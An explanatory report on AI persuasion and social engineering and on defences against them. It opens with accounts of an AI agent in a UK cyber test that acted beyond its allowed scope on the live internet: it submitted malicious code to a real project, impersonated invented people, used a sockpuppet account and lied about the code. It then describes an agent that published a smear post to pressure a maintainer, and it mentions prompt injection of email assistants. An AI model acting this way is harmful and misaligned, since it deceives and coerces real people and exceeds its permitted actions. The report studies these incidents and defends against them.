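The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it gave agents challenges on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents targeted real people instead. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

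| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table doesn't give failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used messages and accounts that this agent had left online.

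In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet and found an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It apparently mistook the project for part of the challenge. It then proposed a change that contained malicious code. Only a maintainer of the project could accept the change, so the agent tried to influence the maintainers. It looked up who they were and wrote to them under the names of several people it had invented. People in the early debate about boxed AI had imagined much the same situation, although here nobody had tried to isolate the system from the internet.

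A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in a secure environment and warned others that it was malware. The agent denied this. According to the technical report, as summarised by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), the agent then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code independently. It had planned to delay this message by a few minutes so that the two accounts would not look coordinated, and it later used the first account to thank the second for its help. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious part with a new version while claiming to have corrected an innocent mistake. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

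This was resourceful social engineering, but not very good. The agent combined pretexting with crude social proof, kept the deception going for more than a day and adapted when someone challenged it. However, it chose the wrong target and convinced no one who mattered. AISI still warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

The agent's intent is less clear. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. But AISI hadn't told it to avoid social engineering either. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which are active in the public versions. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended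 task. Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

It is also unclear whether the agent was treating its victims as real. In parts of its recorded reasoning, it considers whether its surroundings are genuine, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for a character in a test is not lying to a person in the ordinary sense, though the effect on the maintainer is the same. For security, the important finding is that a model can use false identities to reach an ordinary technical goal. How often this would happen in normal use is unknown.

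AISI noticed the activity three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. It shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI has published far more detail than companies usually do after an incident, and it plans to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests.

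### A maintainer under attack

Five months earlier, in February 2026, an agent had tried open pressure instead of deception. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts what happened after he turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun to Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He considered the refusal routine because Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it.

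The agent responded with a blog post about Shambaugh. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and gathered personal information from elsewhere online. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh didn't change his decision. The agent published a second post about the dispute and later apologised.

The agent tried to shame an authorised person into saying yes, which is closer to manipulation by guilt, or even coercion, than to impersonation. It made little secret of being an AI, and nobody has suggested that its code was malicious. Shambaugh found the attack ineffectual, but he thinks it could work today on someone with more to hide or less support. One case is not enough to check that, and in DeepMind's experiments on manipulative tactics, models that appealed to guilt were less likely to persuade.

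The degree of autonomy is uncertain here too. In Shambaugh's follow-up, the agent's anonymous operator claims that they set it up as a social experiment, that their replies to it were mostly five to ten words long, and that they didn't see the post before it appeared. The agent's standing instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be unpleasant. They didn't mention attacking anyone and contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

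Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's speed supports autonomy, since during 59 hours of continuous activity it produced its research and two long posts faster than a person could have by hand. But the operator can't be identified, had an obvious reason to play down their part, and could have made up the instructions. These are one careful victim's estimates, and the evidence doesn't allow much more precision.

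If the operator's account is true, nobody intended the attack, but someone made it likely by rewarding stubbornness and leaving the agent unsupervised. AISI's case has a similar explanation, except that the agent had an almost impossible task rather than an aggressive personality. Neither explanation requires the agent to have wanted to harm people.

Both maintainers were also in a position that made refusing easier. A maintainer loses nothing by refusing a stranger's code, seldom faces a deadline, and works in public, where others can examine the proposal and warn of problems. The employee at Arup and the chairman of Fideuram each believed a superior had given them instructions, and a help desk agent normally has to justify saying no. The two refusals are encouraging for open-source software, but they are little evidence that people in those other jobs would resist the same agents.

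## How far can persuasion go before it meets limits?

AI's lead over human experts in persuasion could in principle keep growing until almost nobody could resist being persuaded by it. Whether that is likely depends on how long AI's influence lasts, whether people act on it, and how much more their views can change.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their four experiments. For the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people, just over two thirds of the original participants, rated the same positions again five to ten months after their conversations.

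| Effect on opinion | Right after the conversation | Months later | 95% confidence interval, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI seems to have kept a larger share of its effect (14% against 5%), but the humans' result is too uncertain to be sure. If the humans' true remaining effect was 1 percentage point, which is well within the interval, they also kept 14%.

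Participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead fell from 14.7 points to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom than in the original experiments to choose an analysis that made the results look good. They limited this by reusing the registered statistical models and changing only the outcome. People who had talked to an AI about politics were about as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a human, so differences in who returned probably don't explain AI's remaining lead.

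It is still unclear how talking to the same AI every week affects people. A second conversation could refresh the effect of the first before it fades, or people could tire of hearing the same arguments. Participants could take part several times, but each of their conversations within an experiment was about a different issue, so the results provide little evidence about repetition.

### Agreeing and acting

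People often hold an opinion for years without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button to sign.

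The AI conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. These are large effects for seven minutes of conversation. But the versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

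Fifteen data points are too few to show that opinion and action are unrelated, since the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it came last of the eight for signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and building up from a small commitment, one of Cialdini's principles, gained 20.6. A mixture of all the strategies did best, with 23.7. But the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart, so the choice of strategy mattered much less for signatures than for opinions.

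AI changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. It would explain why facts made so little difference, because people who already agree with a petition don't need another argument for it.

### Why campaigns change so few votes

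Political campaigns have much more experience than AI of trying to influence millions of people, and their record is poor. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people vote for in a general election is zero.

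Campaigns that contacted people months before an election could change their choices when they were surveyed right afterward, but the effect was gone by election day. The same methods usually failed even in the short term when used close to the vote. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard both sides and can rely on the candidates' party labels. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow.

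Political advertisements have small effects on voters. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 Americans in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that television advertising has larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races, such as those for the House of Representatives.

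The difference between AI's results and those of political campaigns probably has more to do with how persuasion was measured than with AI conversations being longer and more responsive than advertisements. Canvassers also hold conversations, and they still failed to change votes on average. Hackenburg's participants rated a policy just after hearing one side of it, while voters choose between candidates after months of hearing from both. AI's immediate lead over the debaters therefore can't be used to forecast how many votes it would win.

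### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such failures are typical. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He reasons from evolution that if our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and humans would have stopped paying attention to each other. Since we depend on communication, he concludes, we must be reasonably good at deciding what to accept.

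According to Mercier (2017), people check whether a message fits what they already know, whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the arguments are good. He acknowledges that these defences may lag behind new challenges such as clever marketing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that most people would still judge news by its source even if AI produced a lot of junk. This is a plausible reason to expect AI propaganda to have little effect, but it applies less to impostors, who pretend to be the trusted source.

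Mercier was himself conned by a respectable-looking man who said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and needed to get to an emergency. Mercier gave him twenty euros. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a critical review on an anthropology blog, quotes his explanation that lending the money made sense once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, and that calling him a fraud to his face would have been awkward. The reviewer agrees that people aren't gullible in general, but thinks this story shows why deception is common. Every society has conventions that people hesitate to challenge, and someone will always exploit them.

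Other critics doubt that the defences work well. The philosopher Joseph Shieber, quoted by Big Think, points to decades of research in which people were bad at telling lies from the truth. Michaelian draws on this research in *The evolution of testimony* to argue that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are usually honest, not because listeners catch liars. If so, most people have never needed a strong defence against a persuader that lies whenever it helps.

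People can also comply without believing. In *Betting on Scams*, Levy accepts that people are vigilant and asks why competent adults still hand over thousands of dollars in implausible schemes. He argues that the victims probably don't believe the story they pay for. If he is right, a person can lose money to a scam even when their defences against false beliefs are working.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's conclusion for conversations between humans, because people who speak confidently put their reputations at risk, but objects to applying it to AI. Developers train models to produce answers that people like, which makes the models sound just as fluent and confident with no reputation at risk. This is a good reason to be cautious about chatbots' advice, but it matters less for fraud, since a human caller who gives a false name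 has no reputation at risk either.

Mercier's evidence mostly concerns propaganda and campaigns, which try to change what large numbers of people think, often against their existing loyalties. This is difficult for the reasons he gives. His critics' evidence mostly concerns requests made to one person, such as a fake doctor asking for something that a real doctor might reasonably ask for. Social engineering nearly always works this way.

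### Getting people to talk

An AI can only persuade people who read what it writes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people into a conversation. The estimates were $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods. AI would therefore make persuasion about a quarter to a half cheaper, which would be useful to a campaign but is far from irresistible influence.

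In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but it fits the record of campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues add that websites and messaging services can use logins and identity checks to keep AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade. People might also start to dismiss anything they recognise as AI-generated, though in the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

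These obstacles hardly protect a help desk, whose job is to answer callers.

### Signs of a ceiling

None of this shows how persuasive AI could become with someone who does listen. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far people can change their minds, but no experiment has located such a limit.

Making models bigger looks like a slow way to approach any limit on persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling AI's present effect of about 13 points would take roughly a hundred million times as much computing power. Better training methods and instructions produced faster gains, and nobody knows how many more such gains are available.

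*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) also reports diminishing returns. Models became only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes less, as they grew from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But these models were small and were persuading other models, so the result is weak evidence about persuading people.

The share of opponents who changed sides is more informative. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. Some would have changed their answer anyway. About half of the opponents who talked to AI did not change sides, even though they had nothing to lose by conceding. AI is therefore far from irresistible, but too many people changed sides after a single conversation for anyone to be confident that it has reached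 its limit.

### What an intruder needs

An intruder's influence only has to last until the target acts. If an employee resets a password this afternoon, it doesn't matter that the caller's influence will have faded by next summer. The intruder also doesn't have to win over opponents. In the petition experiments, AI's effect on action was concentrated among people who were already sympathetic. A help desk agent is already willing to help a colleague who can't log in, so the caller only has to pass as a colleague. Usually, no one else on the call is arguing against the request.

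What the intruder does have to worry about is somebody raising the alarm. The earlier formula for the chance that at least one employee gives in assumed that the attacker could keep going whatever happened. Suppose instead that the attacker tries employees one after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a report that ends the campaign with probability r, or does neither, in which case the attacker tries the next person. The chance of success before a report is then

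p + (1 − p − r)p + (1 − p − r)²p + … = p / (p + r).

If r is 10% and p is 2%, this is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. If a better persuader doubles p to 4%, it rises to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%. The attacker's chance of success increases substantially but doesn't double, and the attacker is still more likely to fail than to succeed.

Cheap labour doesn't help the attacker here, because at the lower value of p the campaign ends after about eight attempts on average, long before a machine could make a million calls. If no one reported the attempts, the same attacker would eventually succeed, however small p was.

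The formula depends only on the ratio of p to r, so halving the chance of a report helps the attacker as much as doubling the chance of success. A more convincing message may both reduce reports and increase successes. In Francia's survey, adding detail to the emails cut the share of non-clickers who would report them by about a quarter. If r also fell by a quarter while p doubled from 2% to 4%, the attacker's chance would rise from 17% to about 35%.

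### Many attempts at once

The calculation changes if the company can't react between one attempt and the next. Suppose the attacker makes m attempts at the same time, and the company stops the campaign afterwards if anyone has reported it. If nobody has either given in or reported it, the attacker sends another batch. The chance of getting at least one success is

[1 − (1 − p)^m] / [1 − (1 − p − r)^m].

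The top line is the chance that a batch contains a success, and the bottom line is the chance that it ends the campaign one way or the other. With m = 1, the formula reduces to p / (p + r). With r at 10%, it gives these results:

| Attempts before the company can react | Chance of success, p = 2% | Chance of success, p = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 25% | 43% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |

When an attacker makes 50 attempts at once, reports of the attack arrive too late to have much effect on whether anyone gives in. A mediocre persuader that makes 50 attempts at once also has a much better chance of success than one twice as good that makes them one at a time. Attackers have always been able to do this by email, but not by phone, because 50 simultaneous calls required 50 callers. AI could remove that restriction.

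The formula overstates the attacker's prospects in one respect, because a report that comes too late to prevent the first success can still prompt the company to lock the account before the intruder has done much with it. Like the earlier formula, this one treats employees as independent.

### What an average conceals

All these calculations use a single value of p, as if every employee were equally likely to give in. Experiments mostly report averages too, and very different groups can have the same average. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from a quarter of people moving 52 points and the rest not moving.

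Researchers have mainly compared how persuasion affects different groups. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the experiments with debaters and ordinary workers, AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. But two groups can have the same average while the people within each differ greatly, and researchers can't observe how someone who had the conversation would have reacted without it.

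Some campaigns have found unusually persuadable voters by experimenting first. Kalla and Broockman describe an organisation that ran large-scale tests of its canvassing early in the election season, then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The campaign could persuade some voters even though the average effect was near zero, but this approach worked only in some elections and took considerable resources.

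An intruder could gain a lot by identifying the most vulnerable employees. If 95% of a company's employees have a 0.5% chance of giving in and the other 5% have a 30% chance, the average is about 2%. An attacker who calls people at random, one at a time, would succeed in about 17% of campaigns if r is 10%, while one who could pick out the vulnerable 5% would succeed in 75%. Romance scammers do something similar when they message strangers in bulk and drop anyone who seems suspicious. AI makes that kind of screening cheaper, even if it is no more persuasive than the person it replaces.

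The experiments are least informative about people who never volunteer for them. Hackenburg's participants chose to take part in paid surveys and chat with strangers. People who would refuse may be harder to persuade, or they may have less practice at judging what strangers tell them.

### When the stakes are high

Nobody in these experiments risked much. Participants could donate at most a few pounds of bonus money, and signing a petition took a few minutes and brought some unwanted email. Hackenburg and colleagues call the actions they measured relatively low-cost and leave open whether the effects extend to more serious decisions. People who stand to lose their savings or their jobs have more reason to check what they are told, which should make both human and AI persuaders less successful, but AI's lead could grow or shrink.

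Targets respond to the stakes as they appear at the time, and deception can hide the real ones. A password reset that eventually costs a company millions can look to a help-desk worker like a routine request that takes a few minutes. The finance employee at Arup knew he was sending a great deal of money but thought his superiors had approved it. For requests like these, experiments with small stakes may be a better guide than they first appear. They are a much poorer guide to whether AI could talk someone into an act they know to be dangerous, which is what Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were supposed to imagine when he played a confined AI and asked them to let him out.

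## How can a system stay secure when its people can be deceived?

Defences against social engineering differ most in how much they depend on somebody noticing the deception. Awareness training works only if people notice it, while a login key that works only on the real website protects them even when they are fooled. If AI makes deception easier and more convincing, the defences that rely on human judgement will weaken most.

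### Training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails, usually one a month. In four of the five groups, anyone who clicked landed on a training page, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had fallen for. In the control group, anyone who clicked landed on an error page.

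Across the trial's ten emails, trained employees clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (about 12% against 14%). This difference is unlikely to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. A notice about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 2% of recipients, compared with 31% for one about holiday policy. If an attacker emails ten employees who decide independently, training this effective lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 77% to 72%.

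Employees ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who left theirs unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital group also requires annual security training, and employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

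Older studies are more favourable to cybersecurity training. Most of the 142 papers in *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* reported benefits, but most were not experiments, and many had small samples or didn't test employees. A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but barely changes behaviour.

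*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for training. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company for a year, and anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before resuming work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the emails varied in difficulty, with success rates from 0% to 36%. Ho and colleagues also cite research showing that mandatory training was no more effective than voluntary training.

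Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, whether it consisted of videos alone or included exercises. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests because the control group had only 462 people. If about 10% of employees click, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

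Training might even do harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. It estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that a click had no consequences. Pages that explained the emotional tricks or urged people to report such emails largely removed the effect. But because the study was observational and everyone who clicked saw a page, it can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

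Reporting is probably a better aim for training than perfect recognition, since a single report can end an attack. In Rozema and Davis's experiment, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the group. Training did not significantly increase that share either.

### A key that works only on the real site

Phishing-resistant authentication takes the decision away from the employee. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for online logins, give the example of WebAuthn, the technology behind passkeys and many hardware security keys. A login works like this:

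1. When an employee registers, their device creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys for that site. The site stores the public key, and the device stores the private key under the site's domain name.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser gives the device the domain name of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The device looks for a key under that name. If it has one and the employee approves with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, it uses the private key to sign the random number.
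5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

If the employee opens a copy of the login page at another address, the process stops at step 4 because the device has no key for that address, even if the employee is convinced that the page is real. They can't read the private key out to a caller, because they never see it, and the PIN is useless without the device. Recording a signature doesn't help the attacker, because the next login uses a different random number.

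With a one-time code, by contrast, the employee has to notice the wrong address. If they don't, the fake page can pass the code to the real site before it expires.

Ho and colleagues think that technical measures like these may be a better investment than training, although they acknowledge that the company has to equip every employee and replace lost devices. They also recommend password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These are cheaper, but an employee can still copy the password into a fake page by hand.

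A phishing-resistant login protects only the login. Malware can steal the browser's record that someone has already logged in, and an employee who has logged in properly can still send money to a fraudster. NIST warns that an attacker may trick a user into giving away the code that links a new device to the user's account. If a company keeps passwords and text-message codes as a backup, the attacker can ask for those instead.

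### Account recovery

People lose their login keys, so every system needs another way to let them in. To recover an account protected by ordinary multi-factor authentication, NIST requires two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one recovery code and a login factor the user still has, or a repeat of the original identity check. The user can save the codes in advance, or the system can send them to an address on file or to a trusted contact.

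The recovery requirements are mostly the same for accounts with the strongest logins. They are stricter only for users who originally proved their identity in a supervised, in-person session, who must pass a biometric comparison with the sample taken then. A company can therefore follow the standard, give everyone an unphishable key, and still let people recover their accounts with codes that an impostor can ask them to read out. Requiring two codes from different sources makes this attack harder but not impossible.

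The simplest improvement is to make account recovery rare. NIST advises organisations to encourage users to have at least two means of logging in. An employee who loses a security key can then use a spare to register a replacement without talking to anyone. The company pays for a second key but avoids a conversation that an impostor could imitate.

For people who still call the help desk, Infosecurity Magazine's product article recommends software that prevents an agent from resetting anything until the caller has passed an identity check. The vendor has an obvious interest, but the principle is sound, because a caller can't persuade the agent to skip a step that the software enforces. If the check requires a registered device instead of answers to questions, an impostor also can't pass it by knowing facts about the employee.

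The difficult case is a caller who says they have lost everything the software could check. If help-desk agents can override the software, attackers will ask them to do it. Removing the override means that a genuine employee may have to travel to an office, as everyone at Transport for London did after the 2024 attack. A company could accept a manager's confirmation for ordinary accounts and require a visit for administrators, since attackers can do the most damage with administrator accounts. An attacker who deceived a manager would then get into only an ordinary account.

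NIST also requires a notice to the account's owner after every recovery. This gives the real employee a chance to object, but only if they read it in time. At the Co-op, the intruders began misusing the account about an hour after the reset. A waiting period before the reset takes effect would make the notice much more useful, but it would also keep real employees locked out for longer.

### Limiting the damage

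Limiting employees' permissions reduces what an attacker gains by deceiving one of them. In the earlier example of 500 employees who each had a 0.1% chance of falling for an attack, the attacker had a 39% chance of fooling at least one. If only 20 of them have access that could seriously harm the company, the chance of fooling at least one of those 20 is about 2%. An attacker who can identify the 20 will put more effort into each, so the real benefit is smaller.

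The same principle applies to the help desk. An agent who can reset only ordinary accounts can't give away an administrator's account, however convincing the caller's story is. Limiting permissions takes constant upkeep because people's access needs change when they change jobs, and people who lack a permission have to wait for it. Somebody also still has to hold the powerful permissions, and attackers will look for that person.

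A company can hold large transfers to new recipients for a day or two. Fideuram noticed the fraud soon after the transfers, so a hold would have given staff time to act before the money left. The size limit that triggers a hold should apply to the total sent over a period, because the fraud at Arup involved 15 transfers and a limit on each one might have missed it.

Delaying an urgent payment is expensive, but a company that makes exceptions for urgent requests gives fraudsters a reason to claim that theirs are urgent. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the request.

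### Calling back

Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. For example, an accounts clerk who receives new bank details by email calls the supplier on the number in last year's contract, not the one in the email. The clerk only has to remember to call, and doesn't have to judge how convincing the email is. A help desk that handles 100 resets a day and spends five minutes on each check would need roughly one more full-time employee.

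A second channel is useless if the attacker supplied it, as the fraudsters did at Arup and Fideuram. An attacker who gets into the staff directory can also replace the real phone number with their own before asking for anything.

Calling back works worst for the help desk, since callers usually need a reset because they have lost their phone. Help desk staff can instead call the employee's manager at the number in the directory. This resembles NIST's trusted contact, and it works only if the manager speaks to the employee before confirming the request.

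Individuals can use the same method. Someone who gets a desperate call, apparently from a relative, can hang up and dial the number they already have. This doesn't help the victim of a romance scam, who knows the scammer only through the channel the scammer chose. A bank's delay on a large first payment, or a conversation with someone outside the relationship, is more likely to help.

### Two approvers

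Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. If an impostor has a 5% chance of deceiving each of them, and they judge the request independently, the chance of deceiving both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

That is one attempt in 400 instead of one in 20. But if one convincing call reaches both approvers, they may believe it or doubt it together. Let c be the share of attacks in which this happens. The impostor's chance is then

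c × 5% + (1 − c) × 0.25%.

| Share of attacks in which the approvers judge together | Chance of deceiving both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.73% |
| 50% | 2.63% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even at 10%, the risk almost triples. The same thing happens without a shared call if the second approver signs because the first already has. Fideuram's chairman sincerely believed in the orders he gave the finance department, so asking him to confirm them would not have exposed the fraud. To keep the judgements separate, each approver should check with the supposed requester through a channel the approver chooses, preferably before seeing what the other decided.

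A second approver also adds another person who might report an attack. If each approver has a 10% chance of reporting a fraudulent request, and the attacker keeps trying until someone does, the formula p / (p + r) gives the attacker a 33% chance of success against one approver. With two independent approvers who both receive every request, p falls from 5% to 0.25% and the chance of at least one report rises to 19%, so the attacker's chance of success drops to about 1.3%.

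Requiring two people to approve a payment takes up a second person's time and causes some delay when one of them is away. A small firm may not have two people who can judge a payment independently, especially if one of them owns the firm.

### Filters, voices and labels

A filter can remove a deceptive message before anyone has to judge it. Heiding and colleagues tested five language models as filters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails without flagging any legitimate ones. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention.

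Such a small test provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter because most email is legitimate. If 10 of the 10,000 emails a company receives each day are phishing, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about as many false warnings as true ones. To be 95% confident that a filter has a lower rate than that, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm.

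Filters that look for harmful content do badly against slow deception, as they did with the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues generated. To detect such a scam, a system would have to follow the conversation for weeks, and people may reasonably not want anyone to read their private messages that closely.

On the telephone, the agent usually has to detect impostors, but a voice is weak evidence of identity, whether or not AI can copy it. Infosecurity Magazine cites an FBI warning that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to the real speaker. An agent who could recognise every synthetic voice would still be vulnerable to human impostors. In a large company, the agent may also never have heard the employee's voice, and a genuine employee can sound strange on a bad line.

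Labels that identify AI-written messages offer even less protection. They did not make messages less persuasive in the research mentioned earlier, and a criminal can leave them off. Asking whether a sender is an AI doesn't help much either, because Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major companies they tested would pose as humans and deny being AI when asked. A truthful label can still reveal that a supposed friend is an AI, but it reveals little about whether an email from the payroll department is genuine, since honest companies also use AI to write emails.

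### Assistants that can be deceived

Some AI assistants now summarise email, draft replies and sometimes act on messages, so an attacker may have to deceive the assistant instead of its user. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how well 11 models decided whether to follow the links in 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. Each model worked under ten different sets of standing instructions.

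The instructions could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. With the best instructions, the detection rate was 93.7% and the false-alarm rate was 3.8%. At the company with 10,000 emails a day, that would mean about 9 true warnings and 380 false ones daily, and employees would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

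Instructions that told a model to look for one sign of fraud worked well until the attacker could fake that sign. Detection then fell by as much as half. Some capable models also did worse with such narrow instructions than with general advice to be careful. Litvak concludes that assistants need outside information that a well-written email can't change, such as a web address's registration date. The emails were artificial, and Litvak worked alone, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real inboxes.

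An AI assistant can also be vulnerable in a way that people aren't. Litvak cites research in which instructions hidden in an email or web page took control of the model reading it. If an assistant hijacked this way had permission to send messages or open files, it would be another confused deputy, using its owner's authority on someone else's behalf.

AI assistants don't get tired or embarrassed, but copies of the same assistant share the same weaknesses. If 500 employees use one with the same instructions, an email that deceives it once may deceive it 500 times, and an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on it first. A company can limit the damage by letting the assistant sort mail and warn people but not make payments, reset passwords or grant access. Employees still have to make those decisions, and they may check less carefully when the assistant hasn't warned them.

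## How do AI developers and governments treat manipulation as a risk?

Companies can train and equip their own staff, but AI developers decide what a model can do and whom it will help, within legal limits. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires one. OpenAI has removed persuasion from its main framework, Google has added manipulation to its own, and Anthropic has no threshold for either.

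### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium", the second of four levels, when the company stopped testing for persuasion in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

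OpenAI says that persuasion risks don't meet the criteria for tracking in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. The framework tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. It requires a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a realistic scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

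OpenAI doesn't go through the criteria one by one, but measurement is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since researchers have measured persuasion in thousands of people. It is harder to show that the risk is new, because human callers got into Marks & Spencer's and the Co-op's systems without needing AI. Cheap tailored phishing might still count as new, since the criterion covers cost as well as outcome.

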